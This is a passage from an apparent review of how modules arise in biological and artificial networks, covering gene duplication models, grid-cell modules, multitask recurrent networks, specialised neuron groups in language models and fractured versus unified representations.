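The gene networks are the best evidence that interference can create modules. Their fitness included no connection cost, their goals did not alternate, and modularity rose only when the patterns conflicted for some genes and agreed for others. In the first food experiment, interference clearly hurt the networks without a connection cost, but they did not become as modular as the networks with one.

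The difference probably depends on how much has to change before a network benefits. In a gene network, deleting one harmful connection can improve a pattern immediately. A network that learns about food needs a pathway for each season and signals that turn on learning in only one pathway at a time. Velez and Clune suggest that this would take many mutations, and most of them may bring no benefit until the others are in place. Selection can much more easily keep and improve modules that already exist or that a connection cost has produced.

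Modules are also most likely to appear when a network has no easier way to avoid interference. An evolving gene network cannot replay old examples, and a recurrent network with 16 units has few spare directions of activity for 20 tasks. A large network that learns from mixed data can use different directions of activity in the same units for different tasks, so interference alone is little reason to expect it to divide its units between them.

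## Modules as a by-product of growth and copying

Most of the causes discussed so far produce modules because modules work better or use fewer resources than the alternatives. But modules may also appear without these benefits, because of how a network grows. A network trained by gradient descent usually has all its units from the start, whereas living networks gain new parts, often by copying old ones.

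### Duplication and divergence

Cells sometimes copy a gene by mistake. At first both copies produce the same protein, which binds to the same partners. Mutations then make the two proteins differ, and each loses some of its partners. Models of this process, called duplication and divergence, start with a tiny network. At each step, the program picks a node at random, copies it with all its links, and deletes some of the links that the two copies share. Some versions also add a few new links. The simplest versions do not include fitness.

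Copying can form clusters in a chain of four nodes, A–B–C–D. Suppose each copy also gains a link to its original. Copying A adds a node A′ with links to A and B, and the three form a triangle. Copying D forms a second triangle, made up of C, D and D′. Q rises from 0.17 to 0.36, and the chain has become the network of two triangles and a bridge used earlier to illustrate Newman's score.

Copying B next shows why losing links matters. B is one end of the bridge, so its copy, B′, creates a second bridge, and Q falls to 0.28. If a mutation then removes either bridge, Q returns to almost 0.36. If it instead removes a link inside the cluster, such as the one between B′ and A, Q stays at 0.28.

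Clusters form because a node's copy connects only to that node and its partners. New links therefore appear where there are already links, and distant parts of the network stay unconnected.

Real proteins sometimes bind to their copies. *The impact of whole genome duplications on the human gene regulatory networks* reports evidence of binding for about 17% of the human gene pairs that arose when the whole genome doubled, about 4% of those from smaller duplications, and about 0.2% of other gene pairs.

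Solé and Fernández (2003) argued in *Modularity "for free" in genome architecture?* that this process produces modules without selection for them. One setting in their model determines whether the network ends up dense or sparse, and modules appear near the transition between the two. According to Lorenz and colleagues, Solé and Fernández suggested that selection may have kept real networks near this transition because cells need networks that are sparse but still connected, which would make modules a side effect.

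### Comparison with real protein networks

*In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* (Wang and Zhang, 2007) compared a duplication model with the protein networks of yeast and the fruit fly. About 10% of the links in the yeast data came from protein complexes, groups of proteins that bind together. Biologists often know which proteins belong to a complex but not which ones touch. One convention is to link every member to every other, which creates a cluster whether or not all the members touch. Wang and Zhang therefore analysed the yeast network with and without these links.

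They compared each network with randomly rewired versions in which every protein kept its number of links:

| | Q | Standard deviations above rewired networks |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast, with complexes | 0.66 | 47 |
| Yeast, without complexes | 0.65 | 27 |
| Fruit fly | 0.69 | 29 |
| Duplication model | 0.67 | 29 |

Ten runs of the model all gave similarly high scores, so copying can produce about as much modularity as the yeast and fly networks have. The match is only approximate, because the number of standard deviations depends partly on network size, and the simulated network had only 212 connected nodes, fewer than the 227 proteins in one of the yeast modules.

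The model also cannot produce triangles. It starts with two linked nodes, and each copy inherits links only to its original's partners. The nodes therefore fall into two sets, with links only between the sets. In real protein networks, however, two proteins that share a partner bind to each other more often than expected by chance.

Emmert-Streib (2012), in *Limitations of Gene Duplication Models*, compared the modules of 11 real protein networks with those produced by two duplication models. One model resembled none of the real networks. The other resembled only those of the mouse and the plant *Arabidopsis*, and the mouse data were very incomplete. Networks with more modules tended to have a lower Q among the real networks but a higher Q in both models. However, Emmert-Streib had searched for the combination of measures that best separated real networks from simulated ones, which made a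 poor match more likely.

Density is another problem for these models. Zhang and Reinert (2024), in *Simulating Weak Attacks in a New Duplication–Divergence Model with Node Loss*, note that earlier versions either leave most proteins without partners or produce networks much denser than real ones. Their version avoids both extremes by also letting genes disappear.

### Smooth gradients and local competition

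Modules can also form as a body or brain develops. One explanation of sharp boundaries in embryos is that a chemical's concentration changes smoothly across the tissue, and different genes switch on above different thresholds. This mechanism requires separate genetic instructions for each part. Alan Turing proposed instead that competition between neighbours can create a regular pattern by itself, but such a pattern usually has only one spacing.

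Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025), in *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients*, combined the two ideas to explain the organisation of grid cells. Each grid cell fires at positions that form a lattice, and the lattice spacing increases in jumps along the entorhinal cortex. *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* describes evidence for at least four functionally independent modules, although many properties of the cells change smoothly along the same axis.

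In the model, neurons inhibit their neighbours, so activity settles into evenly spaced bumps. The spacing depends on how far the inhibition reaches. If this reach changes smoothly along the sheet of neurons, the spacing also changes smoothly, and no modules form.

Khona and colleagues then added a second interaction, which reaches slightly farther and has the same width everywhere. In the simplest case, each neuron excites others at a fixed distance d. Bumps exactly d apart reinforce each other, so this interaction favours patterns in which a whole number of spacings fits into d.

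Suppose d is 12. The fixed interaction then favours spacings of 12/2 = 6, 12/3 = 4 and 12/4 = 3, and the graded interaction determines which of them wins at each position. As an approximation, the winner is the one whose whole number is closest to what the graded interaction would produce alone:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
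| Spacing from the graded interaction alone | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Number of spacings that fit into 12 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Closest whole number | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Resulting spacing | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The gradient is smooth, but the spacing jumps from 6 to 4 and from 4 to 3. Khona and colleagues call this peak selection because the graded interaction selects one of several peaks that the fixed interaction creates.

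When Khona and colleagues made the sheet longer but kept the same range of widths, each module grew, while the number of modules and their spacings stayed the same. A module can therefore be much larger than the reach of any connection. Changing the shape of the gradient only moved the boundaries between modules.

### What the model predicts for grid cells

The theory predicts the ratio between the spacings of neighbouring modules:

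ratio = (m + 1 + φ/2π) / (m + φ/2π)

Here m is the whole number for the module with the larger spacing, and φ depends on the shape of the fixed interaction. If φ is zero, the ratios starting from m = 2 are 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on. Earlier theories assumed the same ratio for every pair of modules.

In one animal, the measured spacings were 98.4, 65.0, 48.4 and 38.8 cm. The ratios between successive spacings are 1.51, 1.34 and 1.25, very close to the predicted 1.50, 1.33 and 1.25. Across animals, the average ratio was about 1.42. Khona and colleagues predicted 1.37, averaging over four modules and all values of φ.

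The close match is less decisive than it looks, because it involves only three ratios and Khona and colleagues chose the value of φ that fitted best. The measurements also date from 2012, so the model explains data that were already known. Khona and colleagues do report good matches in other datasets. Redman, Acosta-Mendoza and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules*, that cells within a module are not identical.

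The simulated modules also work independently. Silencing one module left the others unchanged, and that module's pattern returned almost as soon as the silencing ended. When all the modules received the same signal about the animal's movement, each module's pattern still moved independently. The wiring changes no more abruptly between modules than within them, so these functional modules don't depend on a gap in the wiring.

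Other predictions need new experiments. If the model is right, no gene or cell property has to change abruptly where the grid spacing does, and blocking only the fixed interaction should turn the jumps into a smooth change. Silencing the whole region and watching it recover could distinguish the model from the one in Kang and Balasubramanian (2019), *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules*, which links a series of networks along the same axis. Khona and colleagues expect all the modules in their model to recover at once, and the linked networks to recover one after another.

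*Selforganization of modular activity of grid cells* (Urdapilleta, Si and Treves, 2017) had already described how a smooth gradient can produce discrete grid modules. There, a time constant varied smoothly across the cells, and connections between cells produced the jumps between modules.

Khona and colleagues also apply the principle outside the brain. *Acropora* corals spawn once a year, a few days after a full moon, when the water has warmed enough. Temperature varies smoothly with latitude, but a reef that is still too cold at one full moon has to wait for the next. Reefs at similar latitudes therefore spawn together, while those farther away spawn a month later.

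These models explain how modules form, but not why the necessary interactions exist. Evolution may have favoured the fixed interaction because separate grid modules help an animal navigate, so a module that forms by itself during development could still be an adaptation.

### Exchanging genetic segments

Duplication cannot explain every network. Lorenz and colleagues describe a study which found that most of the proteins regulating genes in *E. coli* came from other bacteria through horizontal gene transfer, rather than from duplication. Sun and Deem proposed in 2007 that such transfers can lead to modules when the environment keeps changing.

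Suppose a bacterium receives five genes that work well together in the donor. They will probably work in the recipient too if they depend only on each other. But if each depends on genes elsewhere in the donor's genome, the recipient may have the wrong versions of those genes, and the five may not help it. Lineages whose genes interact mostly with others on the same segment of DNA therefore gain more from exchanging segments.

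The theory requires a changing environment, exchange of genetic material, and a rugged fitness landscape. A landscape is rugged if it has many separate peaks, so a population that changes in small steps can get stuck on a low one. Swapping in a whole segment of genetic material can move the population much farther.

*Spontaneous Emergence of Modularity in a Model of Evolving Individuals* (2009) reports that modularity still grows when the exchanged segments have random lengths and starting points, which suggests that the modules do not simply reproduce the segments' boundaries.

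This is a mixed case, because copying supplies the segments but selection makes the modules spread. Exchange would give modular lineages an advantage only if they benefited from adapting faster. Unlike the argument about modularly varying goals, this one does not require new goals to be combinations of old subgoals.

The 2009 work cites two kinds of evidence from nature. The first is a pattern in bacteria from variable habitats, which Takemoto later found to be unreliable. The second is signs that protein networks have become more modular over time, but either selection or growth could explain this trend, since Q can also change as a network gains proteins and links.

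### Telling a by-product from an adaptation

Duplication also makes networks more modular than randomly rewired ones, so this excess is not enough to show adaptation. A better test compares the real network with networks of the same size and density produced by a growth model. If the real network is still more modular, something besides the modelled growth must be responsible, possibly selection.

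Another test is whether modules match biological functions. After Wang and Zhang removed complexes from their yeast network, only 7 of its 22 modules contained an unusually large share of proteins from any of 17 functional categories. Belonging to the same module explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether two proteins shared a function. But the categories were very broad, and Wang and Zhang accept that the removed complexes are probably real functional modules.

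The match is better in yeast's gene-regulation network. *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity* divided it into 18 modules with a Q of 0.50. At the coarsest level, five groups corresponded to broad functions such as metabolism and protein synthesis.

Even a good match would not prove adaptation, because a copied gene inherits the original's function as well as its links. Conant and Wolfe (2006), in *Functional Partitioning of Yeast Co-Expression Networks after Genome Duplication*, studied groups of genes that are active together in yeast, whose genome doubled about 100 million years ago. Some groups had split into two relatively independent networks. A simulation that removed links at a rate depending on the genes' neighbours gave similar results, so copying and loss may be able to divide functions without selection for modularity.

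If modules matter for survival, related species should also tend to keep them. Wang and Zhang found that yeast and fly modules were no more alike than expected by chance. But the two species shared 45 individual links, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. This suggests that selection preserves particular links rather than whole modules, although the yeast data covered only an estimated 25% to 50% of all links.

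Metabolic networks, however, give some evidence that modules matter. Wang and Zhang cite earlier work showing that species are less likely to lose enzymes that connect many modules. They found no similar pattern for proteins.

Selection can also leave traces by affecting which copies survive. *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles* looks at small circuits in which one gene regulates another both directly and through a third. Copying genes at random would increase three kinds of overlap between these circuits equally, but some kinds can be more common than others in real networks. Selection could explain the difference, but so could a bias in which genes the cell copies.

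Lorenz and colleagues object that growth may explain how modules first appear, but not why they persist when better non-modular designs exist. In one model they describe, duplication produced modules in pathways that had to respond to two signals, but the pathways then tended to drift towards non-modular designs that worked equally well.

A defender of the by-product view can reply that drift may be slow. *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* puts the rate of change of protein interactions in yeast at 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per interaction per year, or about one change per four interactions in a billion years. Selection may preserve each link because a protein needs that partner, and so preserve the cluster without favouring modularity. Meanwhile, new duplications can keep creating clusters.

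A simulation could test this reply by growing a network through duplication, then stopping the copying and selecting only for the functions the network already performs. If the modules survived, selection on individual links would be enough to keep them. If they decayed, modules in nature would need continued copying or some benefit from modularity itself to persist.

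## Modules that appear in ordinary dense networks

Some networks trained by gradient descent develop specialised groups of units without a spatial rule or any penalty meant to separate them. Growth by copying cannot explain these modules, because such networks usually gain no new units during training. One view is that having to do many different tasks is enough to make a network divide its units among them.

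### Twenty tasks in one recurrent network

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) builds on a 2019 experiment by Yang and colleagues. They trained a single recurrent network of 256 units on 20 tasks taken from laboratory work with animals. In some tasks, the network had to point towards or away from a stimulus, sometimes after a delay. In others, it had to decide which of two stimuli was stronger. They mixed the tasks during training and used a separate input to indicate which one to do.

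Yang and colleagues grouped the units by how much their activity varied in each task and found about 15 clusters, each involved in only some of the tasks. The clusters corresponded to steps that several tasks share, such as reversing a direction, rather than to whole tasks.

Two of the tasks gave a clear double dissociation. In both, the network received two kinds of stimulus and had to base its decision on one while ignoring the other. Silencing one group of units made the network fail when the decision depended on the first kind, and silencing another group made it fail when the decision depended on the second. A third group was necessary for every decision task tested. The first two groups excited themselves and inhibited each other, and both excited the third.

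The number of clusters depended heavily on the type of unit. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks on the same 20 tasks with different settings. When the units' activity could not fall below zero and had no upper limit, more than 80% of the networks formed more than five clusters. When activity levelled off at a maximum, about 80% formed only two, the lowest number the clustering program could return. L1 penalties on weights or activity made much less difference, and some networks were trained without them.

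Training networks on the tasks one after another, with a method that protected the weights most important to earlier tasks, made their units more mixed in the tasks they responded to. Neurons recorded in monkeys doing similar tasks were also more mixed.

### Clusters that carry out shared steps

Driscoll and colleagues used 15 similar tasks to investigate what the clusters do. They looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. In tasks that required remembering a direction, the fixed points formed a ring, and each position on the ring stored one direction. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring rotated so that the stored direction could reach the output.

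Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks used the same ring by gradually changing the input from one task's instruction to the other's. They counted the mechanism as shared if the fixed points moved smoothly, without any appearing or vanishing. Several memory tasks shared a ring, and two tasks that required sorting directions into categories shared a pair of fixed points. Driscoll and colleagues call these reusable mechanisms dynamical motifs.

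The motifs explain why damage has selective effects. Silencing one cluster stopped the ring from rotating towards the output, which impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. The motifs also made new tasks easier to learn. A network already trained on two tasks that used the necessary motifs could learn a third by adjusting only the weights of its instruction input, about as quickly as a network trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that lacked one of the motifs learned slowly or failed.

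Driscoll and colleagues think the likely cause of the sharing is that the tasks consist of common subtasks. A shortage of units does not explain it, because much larger networks without noise also shared motifs. Their explanation resembles Kashtan and Alon's view that modular structure reflects modular goals, except that here the goals never changed.

Driscoll and colleagues also offer an explanation for why unit type matters. Networks whose activity could be negative had similar clusters, but these lay along directions of activity spread across many units, so a search for specialised units missed them. Motifs that might interfere need separate directions. If activity is penalised and cannot fall below zero, the best directions line up with single units, much as in Dorrell and colleagues' energy argument.

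This cannot be the whole explanation. One unit type in the 2019 experiment had activity that could not fall below zero but levelled off at a maximum, and most networks with these units also formed only two clusters. Driscoll and colleagues penalised squared activity and squared weights in their main networks, so those results do not show that varied tasks alone are enough to produce modules.

### Groups of neurons in transformers

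Language models also learn many skills at once, but nobody divides their training text into tasks. In a dense transformer, every weight takes part in processing every token. About two thirds of the weights are in feedforward layers, whose units researchers usually call neurons.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, searched for groups among these neurons in the model T5. They tested how well each neuron's activity predicted, for example, which sense of a word a sentence used or whether a factual statement was true. They then divided each layer into 16 groups based on correlations between neurons. Neurons that were good at one kind of function tended to fall into the same groups. Disturbing the 3% of groups most relevant to a function brought performance close to guessing. The functions of the groups largely settled after about 15% of training,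 while those of single neurons took about 75%.

*Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (2023) turned a dense model into a mixture of experts. It grouped neurons by their input weights and activated only the groups that best matched each input.

### How attribution patching finds important neurons

Han and colleagues, whose ablation results gave an early example of functional modularity, started from tasks instead of groups. They used attribution patching, which estimates how much every neuron contributes to a task. For subject–verb agreement, it works as follows:

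1. Take two prompts that differ in one detail and need different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is".
2. Run the model on both prompts and record the activity of every neuron just before the answer.
3. Use calculus to find how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would change if each neuron's activity rose slightly.
4. Multiply this slope by the difference in the neuron's activity between the two prompts.
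5. Add up the scores over hundreds or thousands of such pairs, and rank the neurons.

Three invented neurons show what the score picks out:

| | Activity after "keys" | Activity after "key" | Slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Neuron B | 3.0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Neuron C | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Neuron A responds differently to the singular and plural prompts and affects the answer. Neuron B also responds differently to them but hardly affects the answer. Neuron C strongly affects the answer but responds identically to both prompts, so its score is zero.

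A more direct method would copy one neuron's activity from one prompt to the other and measure how the answer changes, but it would need a separate run for each of the 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons in these models. Attribution patching gets all the slopes in one calculation, but it assumes that the effect is proportional to the size of the change.

### Four domains in six language models

Han and colleagues applied the method to six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain. Formal reasoning tasks covered arithmetic, logic and computer code. Physical reasoning tasks included predicting whether an object would float, and social reasoning tasks included inferring emotions and beliefs.

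For each task, they took the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each list has 2,000 neurons, that is about 460 and 120 shared neurons. Two random lists of that size from a model with two million neurons would share about two, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce.

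Next, they tested whether the neurons important for one task also affected another. If the second task was addition, for example, they gave the model 86 + 15 but set the neurons important for the first task to the activity they would have had for 86 + 16. If the answer changed, those neurons mattered for addition too. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

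| | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons, which raises the average to 25.9 points. With each domain weighted equally, the average is about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference in accuracy lost was not statistically significant.

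The size of these losses also depends on the kind of ablation. Replacing the neurons' activity with their activity on a different problem pushes the model towards a wrong answer. In one of the models, Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to their average activity, which only removes information. The loss within the domain then fell from 19.6 to 6.2 points for language and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. Losses in other domains were smaller, at about 0.6 points, so the effect remained selective. But the model can evidently do most of its physical reasoning without these neurons, since it lost only 1.8 points.

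### A model that cannot reason

The overlaps might come from the prompts rather than from how the models solve the tasks. To check, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. It got 77% of the language pairs right but only 3% to 9% of those in the other domains, because it usually gave the same answer to both prompts in a pair.

Overlap in GPT-2 was still 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Most of GPT-2's higher within-domain overlap came from language, the only domain it could handle. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was of borderline statistical significance.

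This is good evidence that similar prompts alone do not produce the full pattern, but weaker evidence that the ability to reason does, because GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training. Comparing models of the same design at different stages of training would better separate these explanations.

### Interference as an explanation

Han and colleagues suggest that the modules arise because sharing neurons between different abilities could cause interference, both when the model makes predictions and when it learns to make them. Predicting the next word of a detective novel, for example, may require grammar, logic, an understanding of people's motives and a grasp of whether a bullet could have taken a certain path. The researchers argue that the modules cannot come from a need to save energy, since nothing in a language model's loss penalises active neurons.

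Interference is a plausible explanation, but the study did not vary the amount of it. Ruling out an energy cost does not rule out other influences on training, such as weight decay. Interference also does not explain why the domains use separate neurons, since separate directions in the same neurons could be enough. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on text with and without one of the domains, then compare how specialised their neurons became.

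### The first steps of training

Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, studied when the overlaps form. They trained Pythia-410M from random weights and applied attribution patching at every step. They compared the top 1% of neurons for each of 14 tasks covering language, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

The strongest overlap was between two tasks that required matching a word such as "this" or "these" to a singular or plural noun. One used regular plurals, such as "boys", and the other irregular ones, such as "axes". These tasks shared about 15% of their top neurons before any training, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Li and Li used a stricter baseline of 4.2%, the average overlap with a third version of the task that put an adjective before the noun. The initial overlap was 3.6 times that baseline.

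The overlap stayed near this level for the first 17 steps, then rose in two jumps. In one run, the jumps came at steps 19 and 80, and after the second, the tasks shared more than half of their top neurons. A second run had similar jumps at steps 23–25 and 75. But the neurons in the shared group kept changing. Over the first 85 steps of one run, 1,124 neurons joined or left the group at least three times, while 165 belonged to it around both jumps. In T5, too, the functions of groups settled before those of single neurons.

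Li and Li go too far when they conclude from the overlap in the untrained model that interference cannot be the origin of the modules. The two tasks have nearly the same form, and the same change of word separates the prompts in each pair. Even a random network may respond to such similar changes with some of the same neurons. Interference is supposed to explain why different domains separate, and that explanation is compatible with similar tasks sharing neurons from the start.

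The study could not test that separation properly, because the model had not learned physical or social reasoning. It covers at most the first 165 steps of two training runs, which also differed in numerical precision. Li and Li do not know what triggers the second jump, or why the version with an adjective initially used no important neurons in the first layer. Putting a random word in the same place did not have this effect. They plan to repeat the work with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and they expect physical reasoning to become modular once that model starts to learn it.

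### Is there a single module for language?

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) reached a more cautious conclusion about finished models. They distinguished formal language skills, such as grammar, from functional ones, such as recalling facts or keeping track of objects in a story. According to one influential view, a single network in the human brain handles all the formal skills and is separate from the areas for reasoning.

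Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle studied ten main tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they looked for a small set of connections between the model's components that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activity from a different prompt. These circuits contained about 0.7% to 3% of all connections on average.

Formal and functional circuits had a median overlap of only 11%. But two formal circuits overlapped by only 15%, so there was no single circuit for formal language. All the circuits used every feedforward layer, which Hanna and colleagues describe as a backbone. Removing the connections common to all the circuits cut their size by half or more, yet the median overlap fell only from 11% to 10%.

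A second test separated the two kinds of task more clearly. Hanna and colleagues ran the circuit for one task on another, scoring it 1 if it matched the full model and 0 if it did no better than a model given the wrong prompt. The median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between the two kinds. Although all these scores are low, grouping tasks by which circuits could solve them put all five formal tasks together. The separation was stronger when the circuits were made of individual neurons instead of connections.

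### Beyond the top 0.1% of neurons

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they select neurons differently. A circuit has to include nearly everything a task needs, so it contains many units that other tasks also need. Han and colleagues compared only the most important neurons, and the division weakened when they included more:

| Neurons compared | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
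|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Larger lists overlap more by chance, but two random lists of 5% of neurons would overlap by only 2.6%, so most of the overlap in the last row is not due to chance. In one model, ablating the top 5% of neurons for a domain lowered accuracy by 43.0 points in that domain and 16.6 points in other domains. The models therefore seem to have small specialised groups within a much larger set of shared neurons.

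Some shared neurons are indispensable. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for units, including those in the attention layers, that were highly active on four very different prompts. In one 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, setting 90 of these units to zero reduced scores on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and multilingual tests to zero, while removing 90 random units had little effect. Attribution patching could easily miss such units, because it gives a score of zero to any neuron that, like neuron C, is equally active on both prompts.

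It is not clear what these units do. Hanna and colleagues warn that a few neurons have unusually large activity, and that disturbing them can wreck a model's performance on any task. Ji and colleagues found that the model still collapsed when they fixed the units at their average activity instead of setting them to zero, so zeroing was not the only problem. Because the domains in these models share parts, none works entirely on its own, but the models can still have modules, just as a car's brakes and lights can depend on the same battery.

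### Domains, prompts and wiring

Han and colleagues chose the four domains in advance, and neuroscientists have not tested many of the individual tasks on people. But a clustering program that received only the overlaps, not the domain labels, grouped the tasks in nearly the same way, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Han and colleagues set the program to form four groups, however, so this result does not show that the tasks naturally fall into four groups.

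Tasks in the same domain also use similar prompts. Seven of the nine physical tasks begin with two solved examples in the same format. When Han and colleagues clustered tasks by the meaning of their prompts instead of by shared neurons, the agreement with the four domains was at most 0.39. They also found that tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. The excess was smallest when they measured similarity with a model that compares whole sentences, which suggests that the prompts account for part of the pattern. Three of the social tasks also begin with two solved examples. If the format matters, these three should share more neurons with the physical tasks than the other social tasks do.

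The separate neurons are evidence of functional modularity but not structural modularity, because Han and colleagues did not measure the connections between the groups. The important neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and later layers, where they read from and add to the same residual stream. A language neuron can therefore influence reasoning neurons in later layers, and probably has to, since the model must process a problem's text before solving it. Comparing the connections within and between these groups with those of random neurons from the same layers would show whether the wiring is modular too.

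## The case that gradient descent entangles computations

Although language models have some specialised neurons, many of the neurons that matter for one kind of task also matter for others. Some researchers expect gradient descent to mix computations like this even when a task has separable parts. Their simplest argument is that mixed solutions vastly outnumber modular ones.

### Counting the solutions

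Suppose a linear network has to pass four independent signals through a middle layer of four units and reproduce them at the output. As in Friedlander and colleagues' simulations, the first layer can mix the signals if the second unmixes them, so all 16 first-layer weights can vary. In a modular solution, each unit carries one signal, so 12 of those weights must be exactly zero. A search with no preference among correct solutions would therefore almost never find a modular one. Qian and colleagues make the same argument about their nonlinear networks.

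Weight decay narrows the set of solutions but, as in the earlier example with two signals, doesn't favour separate channels over rotated ones. The solutions with the smallest squared weights form a continuous family with six adjustable angles, and only 384 of them are modular (24 ways to assign signals to units, times 16 choices of sign).

But the solution gradient descent reaches depends on the starting weights and on which changes lower the loss fastest, so it isn't random. The counting argument shows that modules need a cause, but ordinary training might be that cause, so researchers also have to look inside trained networks.

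### Fracture and entanglement

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network handles one idea with several disconnected mechanisms. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, in which each idea has one mechanism and independent mechanisms don't interfere with each other.

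The function |x|, an example from Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, helps to separate the two faults. Each network in the table computes |x| exactly. Gradient descent then trains it to output 2x, using only positive inputs and changing only k, a and b:

| | Formula | Starting values | Output at x = −1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
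| Unified | k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) | k = 1 | 2 |
| Fractured | a × ReLU(x) + b × ReLU(−x) | a = 1, b = 1 | 1 |
| Fractured and entangled | a × ReLU(x) + b × x | a = 2, b = −1 | 0.5 |

The unified network doubles its output on both sides and stays symmetric, while the second network changes only on the positive side. In the third, b affects both sides, so training on positive inputs makes the outputs for negative inputs wrong. The second network is fractured but perfectly modular, because each side has its own part, so of the two faults only entanglement is the opposite of modularity.

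### The same picture from two networks

Kumar and colleagues wanted to compare representations in networks with the same outputs but different histories. They took evolved networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. A small network generated each picture by taking a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour.

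The researchers rewrote three of these networks in ordinary layers without changing what they computed. They then reset the weights to random values and trained the networks by gradient descent to reproduce the original pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The copies looked the same as the originals.

A unit's activity across all the pixels also forms a picture that shows what the unit does. In the evolved skull network, left–right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network showed no clear symmetry before its output layer. Its units produced irregular patches, many with fine detail that had little to do with a skull.

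Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved skull network, changing one weight opened the mouth and changing another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple network, changing a single weight swung the stem. Changing weights in the trained networks usually distorted the picture, and weights that altered the apple's size also altered its stem. The researchers selected examples that showed both methods at their best, and published the full set.

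They also checked two possible objections. The first is that the evolved networks contain unusual units, such as sine waves and bell curves, but networks made only of ReLU units were disorderly too. The second is that the trained networks might be orderly along directions that match no single unit. Rotating the skull network's activity to its main directions of variation made it look only slightly more organised, and changing weights along random directions still distorted the picture. This makes a hidden orderly arrangement less likely, though it doesn't rule out every possible rotation.

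Lehman and Stanley, who also worked on the original study, found that networks with unified representations forgot much less than ordinary ones. They repeatedly trained both kinds towards a new version of a function or picture and back again, using only part of the inputs, and then measured the error on the rest. But the networks with unified representations broke down if the new version differed too much from the old.

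### Why the path might matter

Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery explains the difference. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a skull, and a face with eyes and a mouth came next. Later mutations changed a network that was already symmetric. Gradient descent fitted the finished picture from the start and learned the two halves separately. Once the picture is right, merging the two computations would not lower the loss.

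The evolutionary algorithm alone doesn't seem to be responsible. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which the same type of algorithm, given Picbreeder images as fixed targets to reproduce, produced networks with more units and connections than the originals. The larger size suggests fracture but doesn't demonstrate it.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which AI models chose the pictures. One resulting network drew a skull that changed fairly smoothly as the weights changed, but no weight neatly controlled the eyes or mouth. Human choices may therefore have contributed to the clean separation in the original, for example if people prefer symmetric pictures. Picbreeder networks also start small and grow, so Picbreeder and gradient descent differ in several ways at once.

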